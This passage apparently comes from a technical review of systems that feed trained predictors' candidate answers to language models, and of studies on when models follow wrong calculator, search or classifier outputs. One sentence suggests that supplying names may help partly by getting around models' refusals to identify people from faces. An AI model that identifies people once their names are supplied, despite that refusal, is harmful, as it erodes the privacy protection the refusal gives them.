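The examples were essential. With ten candidates but no examples, the system scored 49.97%, three points below the predictor alone. One example in each prompt raised the score to 56.75%, and 16 raised it to 60.84%. Examples may help partly because a correct answer in a slightly different form earns nothing, and an example shows GPT-3 what form the answers take. The choice of examples mattered less. With 16 random examples, the system scored 58.66%, about 2 points lower than with 16 examples chosen for their similarity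 to the question, but nearly 9 points higher than with none.

A weaker language model may not gain as much. Yu and colleagues tried the same predictor with a range of open models, and two of the smallest, LLaMA-1 7B and Falcon 7B, reached only 51.8% and 50.5%, below the predictor alone. The prompts for these two models had room for fewer examples, which may explain part of the shortfall. Mistral 7B, a newer model of the same size, reached 59.7%, close to GPT-3. In *Rationale-guided Prompting for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024), a version of Prophet built on a LLaMA model scored 53.2%, about what MCAN scored alone in the original experiments. Adding written reasoning to the prompt raised the score.

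### Candidates compared with retrieved passages

Before Prophet, systems usually retrieved outside knowledge. One of them, MAVEx, also began with candidate answers from a trained network, but then looked for evidence on each one in Wikipedia, ConceptNet (a database of common-sense facts) and web images. It raised the score of a network called ViLBERT from 35.20% to 40.28%. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the ViLBERT predictor, which scored 35.28% alone, and put its candidates into Prophet's prompt. This raised the score to 44.97%, a gain nearly twice as large as MAVEx's.

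They conclude that prompting a language model is a better way to acquire knowledge than searching for it. The comparison holds the predictor fixed, which is a strength, but it changes both the source of the knowledge and the model that makes the final choice. GPT-3 was far larger than the network that weighed the evidence in MAVEx, so it might have done better than MAVEx even with the same retrieved evidence.

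Later retrieval systems with better readers have closed the gap. *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2025) filtered irrelevant material out of Google Search results before passing them to LLaMA 3 8B, and reached 63.2%. Prophet's best published score with GPT-3 was 62.5%, using a stronger predictor, mPLUG.

A language model can also help a trained network. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, had Llama 3.3 70B read each question with a caption and write down what to look for and what facts might matter. They fed these notes into a small network that also received the photograph. On questions with one of the 500 most common answers, the network's exact matches rose from 29.4% to 39.4%. The notes contained facts that the network probably didn't have, whereas in the credit-scoring experiment,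 Claude and the random forest received the same columns of numbers, and Claude's predictions didn't help the random forest.

### Which predictions GPT-3 changed

Yu and colleagues also sorted the test questions by whether the predictor's first choice and the final answer were right.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's first choice right | 54.4% kept | 4.2% spoiled | 58.6% |
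| Predictor's first choice wrong | 12.0% repaired | 29.4% left wrong | 41.4% |
| Total | 66.4% | 33.6% | 100% |

GPT-3 answers correctly about 93% of the time when the prediction it is given is right (54.4 out of 58.6) and about 29% of the time when the prediction is wrong (12.0 out of 41.4). The share of predictions it corrects is 7.8 points larger than the share it makes wrong, which equals the gain in accuracy. The totals are higher than the accuracies in the earlier table, probably because answers with partial credit count as right here.

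These two rates also suggest when the method would stop paying off. Let r be the share of wrong predictions that the language model repairs, s the share of right ones that it spoils, and p the predictor's accuracy. The language model repairs r(1 − p) of all predictions and spoils sp, so it helps as long as

```
p < r / (r + s)
```

With r at 0.29 and s at 0.07, the limit is about 0.80. This is a rough estimate because r and s change with the predictor. Across five predictors that scored between 35% and 53%, the gain shrank as the predictor improved, but only from 9.7 points to 7.8, much less than it would if r and s were fixed. A weaker predictor also supplies a worse list, which presumably gives GPT-3 fewer chances to correct the predictor's mistakes.

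GPT-3 used the freedom that the open list gave it:

| What GPT-3 did | Share of questions | Accuracy of the predictor's first choice | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the first choice | 68.1% | 69% | 69% |
| Chose another candidate | 21.8% | 24% | 40% |
| Left the list | 10.1% | 12% | 42% |

When GPT-3 kept the first candidate, it was right 69% of the time, and when it chose a different answer, the first candidate had usually been wrong. Choosing another candidate from the list raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 points, and giving an answer from outside the list raised it by about 3. (The rounded percentages in the table account for only 6.5 of the 7.8 points.) Allowing answers from outside the list therefore added roughly 3 points, assuming GPT-3 would otherwise have fallen back on the first candidate in those cases.

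Some overrides came from the in-context examples rather than from GPT-3's general knowledge. GPT-3 once picked the low-scoring candidate "lace", which Yu and colleagues point out was a frequent answer in the examples. In another case, it gave a correct answer that wasn't on the list, after the word "leash" had appeared in the examples. The predictor chose those examples, so some of GPT-3's apparent corrections used information the predictor had supplied through them.

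The gains in accuracy were 11 points on questions about plants and animals and 10.5 on geography, history, language and culture, but only 0.7 on science and technology. Yu and colleagues suggest that the science and technology questions need more specialised knowledge. Three people reviewed 172 of Prophet's answers that had been marked wrong, and attributed 44.1% to faulty knowledge or reasoning and 27.3% to a poor understanding of the image. Another 22.8% were correct but worded differently from the annotators' answers, so OK-VQA scores understate how often such systems are right.

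### Closed lists

Some tasks, such as knowledge-graph completion, don't allow an answer from outside the list. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts, such as (Jackie Chan, played in movie, Police Story). Many facts are missing, and the task is to fill the gap in a query like (Jackie Chan, played in movie, ?) with an entry that the database already contains. If a language model writes "Police Story 2013", a program can't match it to "Police Story", so the answer is useless even though it may refer to the right film.

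A closed list avoids this problem because the language model may only reorder the candidates or choose among them. However, the final accuracy cannot exceed the hit rate, because the language model cannot choose a film that is missing from the list. The final accuracy equals the hit rate multiplied by how often the language model picks the right candidate when the list contains it. If the hit rate is 50% and the language model chooses correctly from 70% of the lists that contain the answer, the accuracy is 35%.

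In *CEAR*, Kolluru, Chauhan and colleagues (2021) used a language model to reorder another model's candidate answers, before large generative models were common. The candidates came from an embedding model, which represents each entry in a knowledge graph as a list of numbers and uses those numbers to score possible facts. It captures the structure of the graph but treats the names as arbitrary labels. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to read the top 40 names together and reorder them. On FB15K-237, a standard test graph, the share of queries with the right entry in first place rose from 23.0% to 42.2%.

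Most of that gain depended on comparing the candidates with one another. When BERT scored each candidate separately, the figure was 23.2%, hardly better than the embedding model alone. It fell to 24.8% when Kolluru and colleagues shuffled the candidates, because their order no longer reflected the embedding model's ranking. Longer lists also helped, raising the figure from 31.9% with ten candidates to 42.2% with 40.

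Their results on OLPBench, a much harder test with 2.47 million possible entries, show this limit. The better of their two first-stage models ranked the right entry in its top 50 for 26.0% of queries. BERT raised the share of queries with the right entry in first place from 6.4% to 7.4%, but the top-50 share stayed at 26.0%.

Kolluru and colleagues counted repaired and spoiled predictions as well, which allows a comparison with Prophet:

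| System and test | Predictor's first choice right | Right predictions spoiled | Wrong predictions repaired | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, OK-VQA | 58.6% | 7.2% | 29.0% | 7.8 |
| CEAR, FB15K-237 | 23.0% | 2.7% | 26.4% | 19.7 |
| CEAR, WN18RR | 42.3% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 1.9 |
| CEAR, OLPBench | 6.3% | 30.5% | 2.9% | 0.8 |

On OLPBench, BERT changed nearly a third of the right predictions to wrong ones and corrected only 3% of the wrong ones. It still raised the score, because so few of the predictions were right to begin with. A higher score therefore doesn't establish that a language model is good at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

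### Making a generative model keep to the list

A generative model writes its answer as text, so it can give one that isn't on the list, unlike BERT, which only scores the candidates. *KC-GenRe* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes three errors a generative model can make. It may write a name that doesn't match the database, put the candidates in the wrong order, or leave some out, sometimes by refusing to answer.

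In KC-GenRe, each of the 20 or 30 candidates has a letter, and the language model writes only the letters, best candidate first. At each position the program allows only letters the model hasn't used yet, so the result is always a complete ordering. Each candidate appears as a full statement, such as "Jackie Chan played in movie Police Story?", which is easier to judge than a bare name. Prophet uses GPT-3 without fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to reproduce the first-stage model's ordering on the training queries, where that ordering is presumably much better than on new ones.

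| Test | First-stage model alone | KC-GenRe | KC-GenRe without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki27K | 18.5 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| FB15K-237-N | 22.7 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| ReVerb20K | 28.8 | 33.1 | 28.9 |
| ReVerb45K | 27.4 | 33.2 | 27.3 |

The numbers are the percentage of queries for which the right entry ranked first. In the last column, where the model may write freely, the whole gain disappears. Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuning is partly responsible, because it adjusts the probabilities of the letters on the assumption that the program will use nothing else.

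KC-GenRe also relied on information beyond the list of candidates. On the two ReVerb tests, its prompt included known facts related to the query and to each candidate. Without these facts, the system ranked the right entry first for 28.4% of ReVerb20K queries, slightly fewer than the first-stage model did alone. On Wiki27K and FB15K-237-N, the prompt instead gave a definition of each entry, and removing the definitions reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. These results suggest that on some tasks a language model can improve on the predictor's ordering only when the prompt includes information beyond the candidates' names.

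Using a much larger language model made little difference. With ten candidates, LLaMA-7B ranked the right entry first for 32.4% of ReVerb20K queries and LLaMA-65B for 32.6%, though on ReVerb45K the larger model did 1.7 points better.

### Sending only the hard cases

If a language model mostly corrects uncertain predictions and mostly spoils confident ones, a developer can get better results by showing it only the uncertain ones. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to information extraction, the task of finding and labelling names, relationships and events in text. With more than a few labelled examples for each label, small fine-tuned models beat the large language models of the time, but the large models did better on the cases that were hardest for the small ones.

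Their method, filter-then-rerank, takes the small model's highest confidence score as a measure of difficulty:

```
conf(x) = max P(l | x), over all labels l
```

If the small model's label scores above a threshold, that label is final. Otherwise the language model gets a multiple-choice question listing the small model's top three labels and "none". For "The New Yorker", the choices might be a broadcast programme, a kind of written art, a media organisation, or nothing that needs a label. Ma, Cao and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data.

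Between 0.5% and 10% of cases went to the language model. InstructGPT raised the F1 score by an average of 2.4 points across three datasets. The gain was still 2.1 points when an ensemble of small models did the filtering, so it didn't come simply from adding a second model. Cost and running time were 80% to 90% lower than when the language model did the whole task.

On ACE05, a dataset for detecting events, InstructGPT handled only the hard cases, 0.5% of the total, and raised the F1 score on them from 35.6 to 55.7. So few cases can matter because F1 depends on how well a system finds the real events, and the 0.5% may include something like 8% of those. The text contains about 38 words that mark no event for each one that does, but the small model rules out most of the non-event words with high confidence, so the ratio among the hard cases is close to one to one.

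Reranking by a language model is also most harmful on the easy cases, where the small model is confident. Ma, Cao and colleagues found that it lowered the score on these cases because the language models tended to find names and events that weren't there. In the most extreme version they tested, GPT-4 judged every case without solved examples or a shortlist of labels. The F1 score on ACE05 fell to 5.4, compared with 66.5 when GPT-4 judged only the hard cases and nothing else changed.

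The shortlist itself mattered less. Offering every label instead of the top three, again without examples, lowered the F1 score by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The language model did not always help on the hard cases. On those in FewNERD, a dataset of names, InstructGPT lowered the F1 score from 31.4 to 28.3, while GPT-4 raised it from 31.9 to 40.7.

The method relies on the small model assigning low confidence to predictions that are likely to be wrong. Ma, Cao and colleagues call this an imperfect assumption and expect better calibration to improve the results.

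*Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) describes a system for educational games in which a fine-tuned image classifier gives an object's specific name, such as a plant's species, if its similarity score is high enough. Otherwise, the system gives a broader category chosen by a multimodal language model. The language model doesn't receive the classifier's guesses, so it can't be misled by wrong ones or use nearly right ones.

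### Candidate lists and models that can see

GPT-3 needed Prophet's list partly because it couldn't see the photograph. Multimodal language models take the image directly, and even small ones now match Prophet on OK-VQA without a predictor. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, collected these scores:

| System | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|
| Prophet with GPT-3 | 61.1 |
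| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 61.6 |
| GPT-4V alone | 64.3 |
| Prophet++ with GPT-4o | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to write out relevant facts first | 68.3 |

The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. Prophet++, a later version of Prophet, scored 1.4 points more than GPT-4V, but GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V, so the difference may not come from the candidates at all. A fair test would give one multimodal model the same questions with and without the list of candidates, but Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a test.

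The last row shows their own method and is a like-for-like comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to generate five relevant facts about each question before answering, and its score rose by 6.7 points without any outside predictor. At least one of the five facts contained an accepted answer for 94.7% of the questions, compared with 79.8% for Prophet's candidates. The hit rate was therefore 15 points higher than Prophet's, but the final score was only 7 points higher. As in Prophet, choosing the right answer was harder than getting it into the prompt. For more than a fifth of the questions, the facts contained an accepted answer but the model gave a wrong one. A second language model sorted 1,178 of these cases and attributed 77% to facts that were misleading or obscured the useful one, and 20% to differences in wording.

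*Fine-R1* (2026) goes further by having the language model produce the list of candidates itself, without a separate predictor. The task is to name the exact species of an animal or the exact model of a car or aircraft. The multimodal model learns from training examples to propose up to four candidates, compare their visible features and then choose one.

Separate predictors remain common in search, where the collection is too large for a language model to read. In one entry to *SHREC 2025* (2025), a competition to find the 3D object that best fits a description and a room, an image-matching model shortlisted ten objects. A small multimodal model then scored each one in the context of the room. The system combined the two models' scores and came fourth. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) prompts Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model, with a closed list much like KC-GenRe's,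 containing up to 16 lettered images or documents. The model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

OK-VQA is also no longer a good test of whether candidates help, because many of its questions require identifying only the general kind of object in the picture. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set of 30,000 questions about particular people, places and things. A question may describe one person in a group photograph and ask for a fact about them, or give the fact and ask which person it fits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 models tested, scored 57.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%. Gemini's score fell to 14.7% when a written description replaced the photograph, which suggests how little information GPT-3 had when it read only captions.

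Ma, Liu and colleagues then added the names of the people or things in the photograph to the prompt. On questions about the photograph itself, accuracy rose by about 39 percentage points. The models evidently had learned the facts but couldn't identify the subject of the photograph. A specialised classifier could supply that identification, so even multimodal models of 2026 could still benefit greatly from a good predictor. However, many of the photographs show celebrities, and companies often train their models not to identify people by their faces, so some of the gain may come from getting around refusals rather than from filling a gap in ability.

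The names helped only when the difficulty was recognizing the subject. On questions about how something looks in a different picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event, they added about 1 point. The names were always correct, whereas a real classifier would sometimes supply a wrong one. The benefit would then depend on how often the language model detected the error.

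## The view that predictions mislead: models follow wrong predictors

Sceptics doubt that a language model will detect a wrong name, or any other wrong prediction, often enough. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Predictors make many more mistakes on inputs that differ from their training data.
2. A wrong prediction usually looks the same as a right one.
3. Language models often follow wrong predictions, even on questions they would have answered correctly alone.
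4. Showing a language model predictions therefore introduces errors that it would not otherwise have made.

The conclusion is modest, since even one such error would make it true. Developers need to know whether the predictions cause more errors than they correct, and the premises don't show this.

### A classifier on questions written to fool it

Xu and colleagues tested SuperICL on ANLI, a natural language inference dataset. Over three rounds, people wrote sentence pairs that a model would misclassify but other people could understand. RoBERTa was a target in the second and third rounds, and the classifier used with SuperICL was a RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI.

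| ANLI round | Questions | Language model alone | Classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 59.50 | 41.60 | 56.10 |
| Second | 1,000 | 52.40 | 27.40 | 42.70 |
| Third | 1,200 | 52.58 | 24.58 | 44.17 |
| All | 3,200 | 54.69 | 30.78 | 47.44 |

Giving InstructGPT RoBERTa's predictions lowered its accuracy by 7 points, or about 232 more wrong answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the combination inherits the classifier's weakness. However, the combination was 17 points more accurate than RoBERTa alone. Each of those extra right answers had to differ from RoBERTa's prediction, so InstructGPT must have overridden at least a sixth of the predictions.

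Both readings are correct, but for different developers. A developer who already relies on RoBERTa would benefit from adding InstructGPT, while one who already uses InstructGPT and is considering RoBERTa would do better without it. Neither could tell which model was better without labelled examples of the new inputs.

InstructGPT's prompt also made RoBERTa look more accurate than it was on ANLI. The in-context examples came from MNLI, where RoBERTa is right about nine times in ten. Solved examples from ANLI might have corrected this, as examples apparently did when Llama 3 was given bad predictions on medical questions.

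ANLI exaggerates how badly classifiers do on unfamiliar text, because its writers were trying to make them fail. In the SuperContext experiments, where the data came from new domains but wasn't designed to fool the classifier, ELECTRA still did far better than ChatGPT. The first round of ANLI is a somewhat fairer test than the other two because it did not target RoBERTa, and in that round the predictions lowered InstructGPT's score by only 3.4 points.

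### Errors without a warning

A program often returns an error message when a request is badly formed, but a trained predictor returns an answer to almost anything. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, call a wrong output with no error message a silent error. A confidence score could warn of such errors, but they point out that predictors can also be confidently wrong.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, give a medical example. Many wearable devices use a light sensor on the skin to estimate heart rhythm. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, is more reliable. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on hospital recordings and kept the clear-cut cases. In their test data, the light sensor indicated a regular rhythm in 2,552 of these cases, but the electrocardiogram showed an irregular one in 401 of them, or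 16%. A language model that receives only a heart rate and the word "regular" has little chance of identifying the 401. (Because of the selection, 16% isn't an estimate of how often wearables are wrong.)

### A broken calculator

To test whether language models follow silent errors, Sun and colleagues gave them a calculator that returned wrong results. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and put each one in a prompt with the calculator's output. Some outputs had a wrong digit, some had digits added or removed, and some had the wrong sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

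The table shows the percentage of problems that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No calculator, step by step | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator, step by step | The same, with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.7 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 86 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 93 | 95 |
| Command-R+ | 75.7 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 60 | 84 |
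| Command-R | 52.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 29 | 42 |

Sun and colleagues compare each model's score with the broken calculator to its best score without a calculator. By that measure GPT-3.5 fell by 62.6 points, from 85.3% to 22.7%, though the paper's text gives the largest drop as 47. The comparison is uneven because most of the best scores came from prompts with solved examples, which the basic calculator prompt lacked. When both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the broken calculator lowered GPT-3.5's score by 34 points, Command-R's by 23, and GPT-4's by only 3, while Gemini did slightly better with it. The stronger models could evidently redo the arithmetic and use their own result.

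They then tried three changes to the prompt. The first was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the output. The second added a confidence score to the disclaimer. The third was a checklist for verifying the sign, the size, the last digit and all the other digits. With step-by-step reasoning, the five models averaged 63% with no warning, 78% with the disclaimer, with or without the confidence score, and 77% with the checklist. Their average without a calculator was 77%, so the disclaimer alone was enough to undo the average harm.

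The confidence scores and the checklist had an unrealistic advantage and still did no better than the disclaimer. Sun and colleagues calculated each score by comparing the output with the right answer, which no real predictor could do, and the checklist named the kinds of error they had introduced. These results also cover only the broken calculator, so they don't measure the harm a warning does when the calculator is right.

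In a second task, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, which was right in 300 cases and wrong in 300. With no warning, GPT-4 and Gemini judged 92% of the results correctly, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. Most of the mistakes by GPT-3.5 and Command-R were acceptances of wrong results, so GPT-3.5 accepted between 21% and 42% of the wrong results. After a warning, these two models overcorrected and rejected many correct results.

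GPT-3.5 was much better at spotting a wrong result than at replacing it. The models caught an error more often when it changed more of the written digits, and the numerical size of the error mattered less. All five models caught far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million.

### An object detector

Sun and colleagues also tested a real predictor, an object detector that listed what it found in images for a system controlling a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the robot's view, its task and the detector's list, and had to accept or reject the list. The prompt included an instruction to ignore mistakes that didn't affect the task. If the robot had to put an apple in the sink, for example, it mattered if the list left out the apple but not if it left out a loaf of bread.

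GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 68 and Gemini 60 with the basic prompt. None of the three prompt changes raised either model's score by more than 2 points, and the confidence scores lowered both by 2 to 4. Here the models trusted the detector too little. They rejected many acceptable lists and did especially badly when the detector had made no mistakes. The test has only 214 cases, and the models judged the lists without having to act on them. But it is closer to real classifier use than the calculator test is, and it gives little support to the premise that models follow predictors too readily.

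### Retrieved text and newer models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had earlier found in *ClashEval* that models defer strongly to a different kind of evidence, retrieved passages. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts. A dose might become 1.5 or ten times the true value, and Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, the fictitious Marisole or the absurd Miameme. The standard prompt told the models to use the passage.

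When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 adopted the passage's answer 63% of the time, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 53%, Gemini 1.5 49%, Claude Sonnet 40% and Claude Opus 31%. The paper's headline figure of over 60% applies to only two of the six models. The models followed a passage less often when its answer was further from the correct one and when they were more confident in their own. For example, one drug's maximum daily dose was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

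A classifier's mistakes tend to be plausible because it picks from a list of suitable labels and is most likely to confuse similar ones. The evidence suggests that a language model would find it harder to catch a classifier's mistake when it confuses two species of wading bird than when it confuses a bird with a bus.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 14 newer models that could search the web. The models repeated a plausible wrong answer from the search results 68% of the time, but an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, only 13% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 switched to a wrong answer from the search results on between 33% and 40% of the questions they had got right without searching.

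They also repeated the calculator experiment with a tool that runs code and returns altered numbers. On problems they had solved without the tool, the models adopted the wrong result 33.5% of the time on average, sometimes after working out the right one. The rate was 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 60% for GPT-5.4 nano, even though it solved 94% of the problems alone.

Yang, Song and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool's output, as background text in the prompt, or as information from the user. Which of these they used made a large difference for code but not for other evidence. The table shows how often the false content replaced an answer the model had got right without it.

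| False content | From a tool | As background text | From the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of running code | 39.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Search results | 66.7% | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Summaries by another language model | 26.0% | 27.1% | 25.6% |

A predictor's output normally reaches the language model as text in the prompt. On a task that the model can redo for itself, the broken-tool experiments may therefore greatly overstate the danger. A claim about the world is harder to check, and models followed false claims at least as often when they appeared as plain text. (The three conditions also differ in whether the model could call the tool again, so presentation may not explain the whole difference for code.)

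### Current models with a real classifier

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the errors themselves. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) instead gave seven current language models a trained classifier's own predictions, both right and wrong. The language models had to decide whether a simulated chemical plant was running normally or had one of five faults. The classifier, a simple statistical model, had learned from 300 labelled runs of the plant. For each of 150 new runs, every language model made a diagnosis from a numerical summary of 52 measurements, then made another from the same prompt with only the classifier's diagnosis added.

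The language models averaged 64.7% accuracy alone and 77.4% with the classifier's diagnosis. Real predictions therefore raised accuracy by 12.8 points, contrary to what the sceptics would expect. But the classifier alone scored 83.3%, so a developer would have done better still by using it without a language model.

Kim's counts make it possible to sort all 1,050 final answers by which model had been right alone:

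| Right when working alone | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Classifier only | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

The sceptics' argument concerns the third row, where following the classifier would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The language models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 15 of these 99 cases, and in 14 of the 15 they gave the classifier's wrong label. The models had answered every question twice without the classifier, and in these 99 cases their second answer was never that label, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. The opposite failure was far more common, as the models kept a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier could have corrected them.

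The models responded to the predictions very differently, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 available corrections and abandoned 9 of its 12 right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers and accepted none of 15 corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3 also kept all their right answers, but between them accepted only 48 of 130 corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 fits the sceptics' description best, yet it also gained the most from the predictions, because the classifier was right much more often than Sonnet was.

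The prompt may have made the models less likely to change their answers, because it described the classifier's diagnosis as a "case-specific prior" and not as physical evidence. Kim also chose the classifier partly because it disagreed with the language models often enough to make the test informative, so the counts don't describe a typical pair of models.

In a separate test, Kim gave the models false diagnoses of machine bearings and attributed them to an engineer. The false advice changed an average of 34% of the answers that a model had gotten right, after adjusting for random changes. The share fell to 9.5% on the same cases when the prompt gave more relevant measurements and explained which vibration frequencies indicate which fault. This again suggests that models follow wrong advice mainly when they have little to check it against.

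### Medical images

Many of the 2026 medical studies are small or use invented findings. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four models 20 questions about medical images and then a false finding. The strongest model had answered 13 of the questions correctly. It abandoned 10 of those answers when the prompt attributed the false finding to a radiologist, but only 1 when the finding came from an image-analysis tool. The model saw the tool's finding only if it chose to call the tool, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models treat a classifier's label like a doctor's opinion.

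In *When Prompts Mislead* (2026), a multimodal model identified abnormalities in photographs of the retina. It was right 75% of the time when the abnormality was outlined in the image. Adding a text description that matched the image raised this to 85%, and adding one that didn't match lowered it to 46%. The researchers wrote both descriptions, so the experiment measures the effect of text, not of a real predictor.

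*Meissa* (2026) describes a case in which a real predictor misled a model. A medical agent, a language model that can call other programs, used a segmentation tool to look for gastrointestinal tissue in an image. The tool wrongly marked a large area, and the agent took the area's size as confirmation and wrongly answered that the tissue was present. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which presents a similar system for chest X-rays, acknowledges that the system may pass on a tool's mistakes and that its ability to detect them has not been established. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026), another chest X-ray agent learns from rewards which tool to rely on for each type of question when the tools' outputs conflict.

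### Harm per error and net harm

Researchers who favour predictions object that a test with only wrong predictions measures the harm per error, not the net effect of supplying predictions. Wu and colleagues likewise caution that their results come from a dataset with far more errors than usual and aren't meant to represent real use. When only the passage was right, their six models adopted its answer between 79% and 90% of the time.

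GPT-3.5, the model that the broken calculator misled most, scored 98.7% when the calculator's outputs were right, 22.7% when they were wrong, and 85.3% at best without a calculator. If the calculator were wrong 5% of the time, GPT-3.5 would score about 95%, almost ten points better than it did alone. The calculator would lower its score only if it were wrong more than about 18% of the time. The descriptions of the retina would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to be worth adding.

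This reply is sound, but it relies on the developer knowing the error rate. An overall error rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors the predictor makes. All 14 wrong labels that the language models copied in Kim's plant were false alarms on normal runs, which an operator may find easier to tolerate than missed faults. Another classifier with the same accuracy could mostly miss faults instead. The error rate can also change sharply when the inputs change. A developer who had tested RoBERTa on MNLI would have expected an error rate of 11%, but its error rate on ANLI was 69%.

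## Whether there is less hallucination or only a shift in errors

A language model can invent fewer answers and still be wrong almost as often if it makes more mistakes of another kind. This matters for Yang and colleagues' claim that SuperContext, their method of adding a fine-tuned model's predictions to the prompt, reduces hallucination. Their evidence comes from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages. About half of the 11,873 test questions have no answer in the passage. A model should decline to answer these, and any answer it gives is a hallucination.

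### RoBERTa's answers on SQuAD 2.0

The predictor is RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 130,319 SQuAD 2.0 training questions. It answers with a phrase from the passage instead of a label. Some training questions have no answer, so it can also learn to give no answer.

ChatGPT's prompt begins with instructions to find the shortest phrase that answers the question, reason step by step, give the final answer in JSON, and answer "?" if the passage contains no answer. The passage and the question come next, followed by RoBERTa's answer, introduced only as "a potential answer". The prompt doesn't include a confidence score or mention that the answer comes from a trained model. When RoBERTa finds no answer, the potential answer in the prompt is presumably "?".

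| | ChatGPT alone | With RoBERTa's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions right | 32.35% | 54.65% | +22.30 |
| Answerable questions right | 79.35% | 60.71% | −18.64 |
| All questions right | 55.82% | 57.68% | +1.86 |
| Outputs in the required format | 96.97% | 85.18% | −11.79 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the improvement is large. ChatGPT alone failed on 67.65% of the unanswerable questions, and adding RoBERTa's answers cut that by a third. But for every 1,000 questions overall, ChatGPT got about 112 more of the unanswerable ones right and about 93 more of the answerable ones wrong. The net gain is about 2 percentage points, and most of the change seems to come from ChatGPT being more likely to say that there is no answer.

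Formatting failures may explain much of both the gain on unanswerable questions and the loss on answerable ones. With RoBERTa's answers, 14.82% of ChatGPT's outputs were not valid JSON. Yang and colleagues give accuracy both for all outputs and for valid ones, which implies that about 57% of the invalid outputs were scored as correct. The scoring program probably treated any output it couldn't parse as "no answer". Their Llama 2 results fit this explanation. More than half of its outputs were invalid, and about 50% of those were scored as correct, which is also the share of questions with no answer. If so, invalid outputs account for about 11 of the 22 points gained and 12 of the 19 points lost. Some of these outputs may have been refusals in ordinary prose, but others may have been answers that the program couldn't parse.

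The much larger benefit reported for Llama 2 is based on inconsistent figures. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 2 got 3.72% of the unanswerable questions right alone and 63.65% with RoBERTa's answers and 16 in-context examples. But they also report that Llama 2 alone got 46.48% of all questions right and 31.87% of the answerable ones, which would require about 61% on the unanswerable ones. The 3.72% may be a misprint or a different measure. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

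The paper gives no score for RoBERTa alone. It is therefore impossible to tell whether ChatGPT improved on RoBERTa's answers or spoiled them.

### Discrimination and readiness to answer

A language model can decline more unanswerable questions because it has become better at recognising them, or because its readiness to answer has fallen and it declines more questions of every kind. Only the first is an improvement in discrimination, the ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

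Signal-detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the model has some amount of evidence that a question is unanswerable, and declines if this exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for this case become:

```
d' = z(U) − z(A)
c  = −½ [z(U) + z(A)]
```

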